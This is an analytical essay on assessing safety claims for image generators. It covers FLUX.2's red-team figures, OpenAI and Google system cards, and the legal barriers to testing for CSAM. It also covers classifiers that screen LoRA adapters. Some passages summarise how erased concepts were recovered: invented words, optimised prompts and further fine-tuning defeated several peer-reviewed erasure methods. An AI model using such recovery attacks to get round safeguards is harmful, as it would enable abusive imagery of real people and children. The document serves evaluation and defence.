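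That sentence does not cover deliberate attempts to recover the concept. Anyone making a claim about deliberate recovery should report how much computation and how many images of the target testers needed to restore the concept, and compare this with what it takes to teach the same concept to a model that never had it. Black Forest Labs has published neither set of figures for FLUX.2.

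## Reading a laboratory's safety claim

Black Forest Labs published its case for the safety of FLUX.2 in February 2026. The company says its models have over 10 times fewer "vulnerabilities" than other leading open-weight image models, and that post-training (further training of the finished model) reduced vulnerabilities by 77–98%. It adds that ordinary moderation can remove most or all of what remains. These figures cover only NCII and CSAM, not violence, hate or self-harm, although the company filters for those three on its own servers.

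### The safeguards

The company combines data filtering, fine-tuning, licence terms and filters. The data filter covers several categories of nudity and pornography, and known CSAM. The fine-tuning covers text prompts and uploaded pictures. On its own service, the company attaches information about a picture's origin. After release, it looks for misuse, asks websites to take down offending material and can ban users.

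Only the fine-tuning resembles concept erasure. Black Forest Labs calls it "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model", a fair description of what such training can do, and never uses the word "unlearning". But the company doesn't explain which concepts it targets, what the model learns to draw instead or which weights change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the method resembles ESD, Concept Ablation or something else, and can't use published research to predict its weak points.

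The company gives slightly more detail about its data filter. It joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection charity, in March 2025, according to the charity's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025). Members can use a list of more than 2.7 million digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which can only catch material that someone has already identified. Membership doesn't mean that the charity has tested the company's models. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure*, which the company publishes to comply with a Californian law and last revised in June 2026, mentions filtering for harmful and illegal content but doesn't give figures for how much the filters removed or missed.

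### The tests by Cinder

Black Forest Labs had an outside firm, Cinder, test all five open-weight FLUX.2 models before release. These are the large "dev" model and four smaller "klein" models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions, and ran the same evaluation on other companies' models.

The evaluation used about 3,800 prompts. Some asked for forbidden content directly, while others disguised the request or tried to build a forbidden picture from harmless parts. Others asked the model to alter or combine uploaded pictures. People labelled the results. For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), they checked whether the picture showed someone undressed and whether that person was still identifiable.

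This test is better in several ways than those in most erasure papers. It covers indirect requests and image editing, and its human labelling avoids the errors of detectors such as NudeNet. The comparison with rivals helps people choose between models. The company also deserves credit for admitting that it did not measure resistance to further training.

It is still a commissioned test, in which the developer hired and instructed the tester. The developer also used Cinder's findings to improve the models' safeguards during development, and it doesn't say whether the final round used new prompts. If many of the prompts repeated or resembled earlier ones, the FLUX.2 models had an advantage, because only their developer had corrected the weaknesses that the test found. Testing with prompts written after the models were finished would show how much of the lead remains.

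The company also does not say how often the labellers agreed, or whether they knew which model had made each picture. Both matter for borderline cases, such as a face that only partly resembles the person in the uploaded photograph.

### Ten times fewer

The company's chart shows each model's violation rate relative to that of the worst model in the test, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. If Hunyuan produced violations for 80% of the prompts, a model with a tenth of its rate did so for 8%. If Hunyuan did so for 10%, the other model did so for 1%. The chart would look the same in both cases. If the company published Hunyuan's actual rate, readers could convert every bar into an absolute figure.

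The company also doesn't define the comparison behind its headline figure of "10 times fewer", though its chart shows the models separately. Suppose three rivals have relative rates of 100, 60 and 5, and a FLUX.2 model has a rate of 4. The FLUX.2 model's rate is then almost 14 times lower than the rivals' average of 55, but only a fifth lower than the best rival's.

Cinder also combined results from different tasks. It tested models that can both generate and edit pictures on both tasks, and the others on only one. If a model fails on 2% of text prompts and 10% of editing requests, its overall failure rate is 6% when there are equal numbers of each. A model that only accepts text and fails on 5% of prompts would look safer, even though it fails more often on text prompts. Combining the tasks could make FLUX.2, which does both, look less safe as easily as safer. Separate results for each task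 would show how it compares with other models on the same task.

Finally, the company doesn't say whether each model received all 3,800 prompts. If it did, and the prompts were divided equally between text and editing and between NCII and CSAM, each of the four groups had 950 prompts. A model with no failures in a group could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%. If the 3,800 prompts were split among ten models, each group had 95 prompts per model, and the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The company also doesn't say how many pictures each model generated per prompt, so the results don't show what someone could get by trying repeatedly.

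### The 77–98% reduction

A percentage reduction means little without the starting rate. If 20% of prompts produced a violation before post-training, a 77% reduction would leave 4.6% and a 98% reduction would leave 0.4%. With a starting rate of 60%, the remaining rates would be 13.8% and 1.2%. Whatever the starting rate, a 77% reduction leaves more than 11 times as many violations as a 98% reduction. Black Forest Labs doesn't say which models or kinds of content the 77% and 98% figures apply to, so the weaker result could be for the model or the kind of abuse that matters most.

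The two headline figures together suggest that post-training was not the only reason for the lead over rivals. If one released model has exactly a tenth of its rivals' rate after post-training reduced its own rate by 77%, then before post-training it had 0.1/0.23, or about 43%, of the rivals' rate. Data filtering might explain that earlier lead, but the company has not published a comparison that would separate the effects.

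The smallest models had the fewest vulnerabilities. Black Forest Labs stresses this because it expects them to be the models people most widely run on their own computers. But a smaller model may be worse at following a complicated request, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 was in the test of harmful combinations. Some of its safe pictures may therefore be failures to follow the prompt. Cinder's labellers recorded how each model avoided a violation, for example by ignoring the prompt, cropping the picture or hiding part of it, and Black Forest Labs used these notes to adjust its fine-tuning. Publishing the totals would help outsiders judge whether the small models are safer or just less capable.

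### Moderation and picture quality

The claim that moderation can remove nearly all remaining vulnerabilities comes from later tests with Cinder, but the company doesn't report the rates or name the filters. The claim is weakest for the two 4-billion-parameter models, which the company expects to spread widely under a licence that doesn't require filters.

The chart includes Elo ratings as evidence of quality. These rank models by how often people prefer their pictures to those of other models. The ratings show that FLUX.2 can still compete with its rivals after safety training, but a comparison of the same model before and after training is needed to tell how much worse it got. A highly rated model may still have been made worse by training at drawing swimmers, medical illustrations or classical nudes.

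Alice, a security company that also tested FLUX models, provides even fewer figures. *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026) describes how the company wrote hundreds of hostile prompts for Black Forest Labs. Alice found that early versions, before safety training, could produce sexually explicit pictures and NCII, and its findings informed retraining. This fits the claim that post-training helped, but Alice gives no rates from before or after retraining. The page also advertises Alice's services, so its statement that the work let the client "release with confidence" adds little evidence.

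### What OpenAI and Google publish

According to OpenAI's safety report, *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), the company filters its training data, and a language model checks each request before the image model receives it. A separate safety model then checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and later checks the finished picture. The report describes no attempt to make the image model forget a concept.

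The company tested the whole system with prompts designed to break its rules, and reports absolute rates. Images 2.5 comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. These are some of the results for Sunburst and for the older Images 2.0:

| Content | System | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All categories | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
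| Sexual | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Extremism | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Extremism | Images 2.0 | 76.9% | 20.5% | 2.56% |

In OpenAI's test, failures fell from four to one on 193 sexual prompts and from one to zero on 39 extremism prompts. OpenAI could have advertised these results as reductions of 75% and 100%, but it notes that none of the changes in the share of unsafe pictures is statistically significant. It also reports that the rate for prompts about wrongdoing rose slightly, from 2.45% to 2.86%. Black Forest Labs' figures of 77–98% may rest on far larger numbers, but nobody outside the company can check without the counts.

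Blocking accounted for most of the protection against sexual content. The "blocked" column includes requests that OpenAI stopped before the model generated an image, so readers can't tell from the results what the model would produce without its filters.

The card also has weaknesses. It compares OpenAI's new system only with the previous one and uses automatic labels, which OpenAI warns may contain errors. If the automatic grader and the safety model miss the same kinds of picture, the true failure rate is higher than the reported one. Black Forest Labs used human labellers and compared its models with rivals, but published only relative results. A company could use human labellers, compare its models with rivals and publish absolute results in the same test.

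The figures also describe a product that OpenAI has since updated. Its *Deployment safety* site lists a separate system card for Images 2.6, which came out on 4 November. OpenAI says in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people now create 4 billion pictures a week with its tools. Multiplying that number by 1.09% would be a mistake, because few ordinary users write prompts like those in the test. But at this scale, even one failure per million pictures would mean 4,000 failures a week.

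Google's cards for its image models cover both safety and performance. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the card for Nano Banana 2, has a section on content safety and describes work with internal safety and responsibility teams. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the rules on acceptable use. The performance results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* include rival models and margins of error. On overall preference, for example, the model scored 1,073 ± 5 without web search, compared with 1,047 ± 5 for OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5. Safety comparisons between companies would be much easier to read in this format.

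### What companies told Thorn

Eleven technology companies have agreed to follow child-safety principles and report on their progress. In *Safety by Design*, Portnoff and Simpson (2025) collected the reports covering April 2024 to April 2025 for Thorn, a child-safety organisation. Thorn did not audit the reports, and it listed the gaps between promises and practice only for companies that agreed to this analysis. Thorn also has a commercial interest in the field, since companies including OpenAI use its detection software.

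Many of the figures measure how much a company tested or detected. Google says that it wrote over 19,000 test prompts on child safety and evaluated more than 700,000 responses in 2024, but its account of the testing doesn't include the share of responses that broke the rules. Civitai, a site where people share image models, detected 338,292 prompts seeking sexual or exploitative content involving children, and 191 AI-generated abuse pictures among the outputs. These counts include only what its systems caught, and the 75–80% accuracy it reports for its output detectors doesn't show how many abusive pictures they miss.

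A company may also report no known failures because it has few ways to find them. Invoke, which runs an image-generation service, says it has not identified an abusive request that its prompt monitoring missed. But Portnoff and Simpson note that Invoke had not yet added detection of abusive pictures in its outputs, so it could easily have failed to notice a request that got past the monitor.

Mistral AI reports that it has checked 100% of its datasets for CSAM and other child exploitation material. Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that this refers to filtering for sexual content in general. Such a filter can miss abuse material that contains no nudity. Mistral did not disclose how well its classifiers perform. It also had no image generator of its own and relied on Black Forest Labs, so any assessment of its image feature's safety depended partly on claims like those about FLUX.2.

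Meta says that US federal law forbids creating CSAM, or trying to, even to test a safety system, which makes better evidence harder to get. Black Forest Labs doesn't explain how Cinder dealt with such limits. Companies also have good reason not to publish their prompts, which could help people misuse the models, but they can still publish the number of prompts of each type, the failure rates and the labelling rules.

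A safety claim that relies on a filter needs performance figures for that filter. *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that makers of CSAM detectors should publish how well their detectors perform, for example on photographs and on AI-generated pictures. Fewer than five commercial classifiers exist for detecting new CSAM, so many services depend on the same few products. OpenAI (2026) published a card for its CSAM classifier in November, with sections on precision in live use, performance across demographic groups and known limitations.

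### Who claims to have changed the model

The companies' descriptions differ most in what they say about the model itself:

| Company | Training data | The model | Checks around the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.2 | Filters nudity, pornography and known CSAM | Fine-tunes it to suppress concepts | Filters on its own service; licence requires them for the most capable open models |
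| OpenAI, Images 2.5 | Filters harmful and sensitive content | Describes no removal of concepts | Refuses requests; blocks uploaded and finished pictures |
| Google, in its report to Thorn | Filters CSAM and other exploitative content | Mentions "guardrails" without describing them | Detects abusive prompts and uploads |
| Meta, in its report to Thorn | Filters CSAM, except in sources it considers already safe | Fine-tunes it to fix problems found in tests; trains it to recognise abusive prompts | Blocks outputs on its own service |

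Black Forest Labs comes closest to claiming concept erasure. Meta's fine-tuning might include something similar, but training a model to recognise and refuse a request is different from training it not to draw the content. OpenAI's claim is about what reaches the user, so tests of the whole service can support it. A claim that the weights themselves suppress content needs tests with every filter switched off.

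### Questions to ask about a safety claim

1. **What does the claim cover?** Look for the exact content, the version of the model and the kind of user: someone typing prompts, someone who has the weights, or someone who trains the model further.
2. **Where is the safeguard?** Filtering the training data, changing the weights, refusing a request and blocking a picture are different measures. Did anyone test the model without its filters?
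3. **What did the developer do to the weights?** For an erasure claim, ask for the target, anchor and retained concepts, and which parts of the model changed.
4. **What are the absolute failure rates?** Ask for them before and after the change, separately for each kind of content and for text and editing.
5. **How large was the test?** Find the number of prompts per model and category, the number of pictures per prompt, and whether a failure means a prompt or a picture.
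6. **Which models are in the comparison?** "Ten times safer" could refer to the average rival, the worst one or the best. All the models should have faced the same tasks.
7. **Had the developer seen the test?** If earlier rounds guided the safety training, the final round needs new prompts.
8. **Who labelled the pictures?** For people, ask about the instructions and how often they agreed. For a detector, ask for its precision and recall on pictures from this model.
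9. **Who controlled the results?** Find out who paid the testers, who chose the questions and whether the testers could publish an unfavourable answer.
10. **What did the model lose?** The best evidence compares the same model before and after the change, including on harmless pictures close to the target.
11. **What happened under stronger attacks?** For an open-weight model, ask for tests that search for inputs using the weights, and for failure rates after both harmless and deliberate further training.
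12. **Do the figures describe the current product?** A new model, filter or licence can make an old result irrelevant.

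## What peer review and outside testing add

People outside a development team can check its safety claims in four ways. In peer review, a conference or journal asks other researchers to judge a paper before accepting it. In replication, another team repeats the experiment. In a commissioned test, the developer hires and instructs an outside firm. In an independent test, the testers design the test themselves and can publish the result even if the developer dislikes it.

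| Check | What the checker usually sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The paper and its supplement, sometimes the code | The conference or journal, though the authors can withdraw the paper or send it elsewhere |
| Replication | The published description, plus any code and weights that the first team released | The team that repeats the work |
| Commissioned test | Whatever the developer provides, which can include unreleased models | Usually the developer |
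| Independent test | Released weights, public services or published documents | The testers, within the law and the service's terms |

Commissioned testers often get the best access to a model but have the least control over what is published. Cinder, for example, tested early versions of FLUX.2, but Black Forest Labs published only relative figures. A developer could fix this by agreeing in advance that the testing firm will publish all its results. Independent testers can publish what they like, but they can test only what they have access to.

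### What peer review has missed

Reviewers judge whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, but they rarely run the code. ESD appeared at ICCV 2023 and UCE at WACV 2024, both peer-reviewed computer vision conferences. Pham and colleagues then used invented words to recover concepts that both methods had supposedly erased. Optimised prompts later brought back churches that SalUn, from the machine learning conference ICLR 2024, had erased. Further training on harmless pictures reversed most of the erasure by AdvUnlearn, from NeurIPS 2024. The success rates of two peer-reviewed attacks, FGPI and RPG-RT, also collapsed when Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored the pictures with a better detector.

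Reviewers can't be expected to invent every later attack, but some of these gaps were visible at the time. A reviewer could have asked the ESD team to weaken its claim about people who have the model's parameters or support it with stronger evidence. A reviewer could also have asked how often a detector is wrong on the pictures in question, which takes no new technique.

The best argument for peer review here is that later reviewed papers found many of these faults. The study by Pham and colleagues appeared at ICLR 2024, and the probes by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues and the benchmark by Chen and colleagues both appeared at NeurIPS 2025. Later papers usually correct such errors within a year or two, but this helps less when a developer has already released a model based on the first paper. Correction also depends on someone attacking the method, and many methods from 2026 have few published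 results except those from the teams that designed them.

Review may also improve papers in ways readers don't notice. The published version of Lu and colleagues' study has an extra probe and a more cautious definition of removal. Reviewers may have asked for these changes, or the team may have made them anyway. ICLR and NeurIPS post the reviews of accepted papers on OpenReview, where anyone can read them. CVPR and ICCV, where MACE and ESD appeared, keep theirs private.

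### Repeating other people's experiments

Most replication in this field happens incidentally, when a team runs older methods to compare them with its new one. The results for the older methods often differ from the original results or from each other, as ESD's results for churches and nudity did.

Such gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but they don't show that anyone reported a false result. The teams used different settings, and a comparison table rarely gives enough detail to find out which setting mattered. Researchers also have much more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune a rival's.

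A proper replication would start from the original code and settings, reproduce the published figure, and only then change one thing at a time. Missing code makes this hard, as Kharlapenko and colleagues found with FGPI. Shared libraries such as eval-unlearn should help with future disputes.

### Authors who work for companies

Company researchers have helped write some of the main papers. Concept Ablation's team included people from Adobe, SalUn's included one from IBM, and Friedrich, who co-wrote *No Safe Dose*, works at Black Forest Labs. These affiliations are relevant but don't prove bias. *No Safe Dose* found limits to filtering, which is awkward for Black Forest Labs because the company relies on it. Researchers from Google and Microsoft also helped write *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, one of the field's more sceptical papers.

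The researchers who invent an erasure method are nearly always the first to test it, and they choose the prompts, the detector and the methods used for comparison. This conflict of interest is more common than those involving employers.

### Why nobody can simply test for CSAM

Outside testing is weakest for the most serious harms, such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation without Generation* that the model-sharing site Civitai uses a form of concept erasure to keep its online generator from producing CSAM. The usual test is to prompt the model and count the failures, but here every failure would be an illegal image. According to the paper, even an unsuccessful attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the intention.

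*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) finds that criminal consequences may extend beyond the person typing the prompts to developers, researchers and company representatives, depending partly on the type of image, the moderation policy and the model's intended purpose. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as legally blocked from testing for CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII, or at serious legal risk if they try. As a result, it says, they can't tell when a safeguard fails or check that a fix has worked.

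American law has become less uniform than such statements suggest. In autumn 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* that the First Amendment protects private possession of AI-generated abuse images, provided they show no real person and never leave the house. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, calls the ruling "narrow by design" and reports that the judge invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents behind it. The ruling gives little protection to a company whose staff would make the images at work and pass them to colleagues for labelling. A tester also can't be sure in advance that a model won't draw a real child.

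Researchers have mostly used harmless stand-ins for the illegal material, as Creţu and colleagues did. Tests with stand-ins can show how well a type of safeguard works on a similar combination of concepts, but not whether a particular model will produce the illegal material.

### The UK's testing defence

In Britain, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain criminal charges. The testing must be for investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used to do so.

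The defence could cover much more than CSAM. The Act's list of offences also includes extreme pornography, sharing intimate pictures, creating fake intimate pictures of adults, and possessing written advice on abusing children. Because the list includes the new offence of making or adapting a "CSA image-generator", regulations could protect a tester who trains an erased model further to see whether the erased ability comes back.

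The Act leaves the choice of testers to ministers. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates. The government's AI Security Institute expects a small number of organisations to work under strict conditions, which it is helping to design, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The government also plans a group of experts to oversee the work, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). Its tasks would include preventing leaks of illegal images and looking after the researchers who have to see them.

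Ministers can charge testers fees and suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and the regulations can make breaking its conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament has to approve the regulations but not each authorisation. The UK government argues that testers and technical conditions will change too quickly for Parliament to approve each one.

Ministers have had the power to make regulations since 29 June 2026 but do not appear, from the public record, to have used it. Without regulations there is no defence, so a company that generated CSAM to test its model today could still face prosecution. An August copy of the Act also listed the image-generator offence as not yet in force. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says this offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse and won't criminalise AI developers.

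Another offence, in force since 29 June, is more relevant to ordinary developers. It covers making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate pictures, if a reasonable person would consider that its intended use. The accused has a defence if they can prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the subject's consent. A company worried about this offence has good reason to keep evidence that its safeguards work.

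The testing defence would allow better evidence but wouldn't guarantee its independence, because a developer could be authorised to test its own model. Section 111 doesn't require anyone to publish results, although ministers might make publication a condition. Testing is also voluntary, and The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery* reports that the child-protection charity NSPCC supports the plan but wants testing to be mandatory.

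### Judging an adapter without making a picture

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, tried to avoid the legal problem altogether. Their method, Gaussian probing, examines how a LoRA adapter changes the model's internal activations. A site that hosts adapters could use it to screen them before anyone downloads them:

1. The program attaches the adapter to its base model and feeds in random noise, without a prompt.
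2. It runs the noise through the model and records the activations at chosen layers at each step. It never decodes the result into a picture.
3. It averages the activations over the steps and over many samples of noise.
4. A classifier uses these averages to decide what kind of material the adapter learned from. Its training examples are adapters that people have already labelled.

In its simplest form, the average is:

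feature = (1/mT) Σ H(t, ν)

Here H(t, ν) is the activation at step t for noise sample ν, T is the number of steps and m is the number of samples. If one activation is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over three steps for one sample, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for another, the feature is 0.5. The program does this for many activations at once, so every adapter gets a list of numbers of the same length.

The method assumes that an adapter changes the model's activations in a characteristic way even when the prompt doesn't ask for the adapter's subject. For a small change Δ to the weights, the activations shift by approximately JΔ, where J describes how strongly each activation responds to each weight. Weight changes that hardly affect the activations therefore have little effect on the feature. A classifier that uses the raw weights lacks this protection and may learn irrelevant patterns in how people train adapters.

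Suriyakumar and colleagues studied about 1,000 adapters from Civitai and found that those trained on adult content tended to have larger weight changes, so a classifier could do well by measuring size alone. Gaussian probing and a classifier based on raw weights initially had similar AUROC scores, 0.924 and 0.920. AUROC is the probability that a random adult adapter gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. When the researchers scaled every layer's change to the same size, the raw-weight classifier's score fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose slightly to 0.943.

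### What "100 percent" means

For the main test, organisations with legal authority to hold CSAM adapters kept them throughout, and the researchers never possessed them. The classifier had to separate these from ordinary and adult adapters collected from Civitai. Over five rounds, each using different adapters for testing, it found every CSAM adapter:

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Found | Miss rate that the result can't rule out |
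|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 74 | 74 | 4% |

The last column uses the same calculation as for any test with no failures, at 95% confidence. The calculation assumes the adapters are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if several came from the same person.

A press release on the work, reposted in WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, says the method identified CSAM adapters "with 100 percent accuracy". The paper more precisely calls this recall, which, unlike accuracy, doesn't count false alarms. On FLUX.1, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.21% of the ordinary adapters. It also flagged 1.90% of the adult ones, though the researchers point out that some of these may have been trained on abuse images. They also warn against reading the results as near-perfect detection in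 real use.

False alarms matter because CSAM adapters should be rare among uploads. Suppose a site receives 100,000 adapters for FLUX.1, and 100 of them are CSAM adapters. With perfect recall and a false alarm rate of 4.21%, the site would flag all 100, along with about 4,200 harmless ones. About one flag in 43 would be correct, and staff couldn't check the flagged adapters by generating images. The method would still greatly narrow the search, but it couldn't justify automatically accusing users.

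The comparison may also be flawed because the CSAM adapters reached the researchers through authorised organisations, while the others came from Civitai. If the two groups differed in their training software or base checkpoints, the classifier could have learned some of those differences. An earlier experiment with 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adult adapters, trained with randomly varied settings, makes this less worrying. In that experiment, Gaussian probing mostly responded to content on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1, but on SDXL it seemed to respond to both content and quirks of particular datasets.

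The method also covers less than the press release implies. It screens for adapters trained directly on abuse images, but doesn't cover merged models, harmless adapters that become dangerous in combination, or the capabilities of a base model by itself. It therefore can't show whether concept erasure has removed a model's ability to produce CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave base models to future work and say that their method needs testing against more kinds of evasion.

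Peer review adds little here, because the work was a spotlight paper at a workshop of ICML, a major machine learning conference, and workshops usually review papers less thoroughly than the main conference does. The researchers withheld, for good reasons, where the CSAM adapters came from and how they were verified, so only another authorised team could check the 100% figure. An independent check would be valuable because Thorn sells detection software and may help organisations deploy this method.

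### A second team looks at the weights

The UK's AI Security Institute provided a partial check in July 2026. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) ran an early version of Gaussian probing on 957 harmless adapters, each trained on one subject, such as a kind of bird, a type of scenery or faces of a certain age. The method distinguished the seven categories well, so it works for people who didn't invent it. The experiment included no CSAM adapters, so it doesn't directly test the 100% result.

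Africa and colleagues' own method did about as well without running the model at all. It treats an adapter's change to one layer, in simplified form, as:

ΔW = γwaᵀ

For an input x, the adapter adds γ(aᵀx)w to the layer's output. The vector a determines which inputs trigger the change, w sets its direction, and γ sets its strength. If a = (1, 0), w = (0, 1), γ = 2 and x = (3, 5), the adapter adds (0, 6). Doubling γ gives (0, 12), which is longer but points the same way. The program extracts this direction from each layer and gives them all to a simple classifier.

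This partly answers Suriyakumar and colleagues' objection to reading the weights. Their raw-weight classifier failed when the size of the changes was no longer informative, but a direction doesn't depend on size. Africa and colleagues also tried to predict each adapter's training settings from the directions and did no better than chance, which suggests the directions mainly reflect the subject.

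Their most relevant test distinguished between adapters trained on faces of children, young people and adults, with an AUROC of 0.993. But an adapter that draws children is usually harmless, so a working screen would also have to recognise sexual content and recognise when an adapter combines the two. When someone hid the subject behind a secret trigger word, the method only partly recovered it.

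Their survey of 63,288 adapters from a large hosting site shows why such tools are needed. Only 21% came with a detailed training record, and uploaders can write anything in an adapter's description. About 69% were for FLUX models, the family on which Gaussian probing had the most false alarms.

A reliable screen could also affect a site's legal position in Britain. Once the image-generator offence is in force, a site won't be liable under it for a user's upload if the site didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. Courts may have to decide whether an uncertain flag from a classifier counts as knowing.

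### Protecting outside testers

Companies can close the accounts of people who test their commercial services, or sue them for breaking the terms of service. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers published an open letter asking companies to offer a "safe harbor" to people who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Companies would promise not to take legal action against these testers and would protect their accounts, for example by letting an independent body review suspensions. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

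Such promises would follow the example of computer security, where many companies already make them and the US Department of Justice has safeguards for well-meaning researchers. Stanford HAI says AI safety researchers have nothing comparable.

Such promises would help with tests like those by Kharlapenko and colleagues, but less with tests of open-weight models, which researchers can run without an account. They also can't protect testers from prosecution, because a company can waive only its own legal claims. Testers can often solve that problem for fake intimate pictures by using consenting adults as subjects, but they can't do this for CSAM.

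Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a proposal by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, for a legal safe harbour that would let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. In January 2026, after X's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised pictures of people without their consent, she called for immediate congressional hearings on the idea.

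Pixel Envy's blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but doubts that Grok's developer, xAI, is much interested in making its model safer. A safe harbour would remove a good excuse for not testing, but a company that does not want to test still will not. If the safe harbour protected only developers, the public would depend on what they chose to report, so outside testers would need the same protection.

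### Checking the documents

Outsiders can scrutinize some aspects of a model without access to it. EU law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, based on an official template. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026) covers the summary for the model Black Forest Labs released in July as the successor to FLUX.2. The lab evaluated the summary on 4 August, three days after the company last updated it.

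The summary scored 76% for transparency, a B, and 59% for usefulness, a C. It did best on public datasets and data collected from the web. The section on private data scored 36% for completeness, and AIAL wanted a better description of datasets the company obtained from third parties. The summary scored lowest on data processing, with 17% for completeness and 22% for usefulness.

The data processing section of the EU template matters most for safety because it is where developers are asked to explain how they removed illegal content. But the section also covers copyright, and AIAL writes mainly with rights holders in mind, so the low marks don't necessarily mean the company said too little about CSAM.

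AIAL chose its own criteria and published the grades itself, so Black Forest Labs had no control over the verdict. But AIAL graded a summary and had no access to the training data. A summary could get full marks and describe a filter perfectly without disclosing how many illegal pictures the filter had missed.
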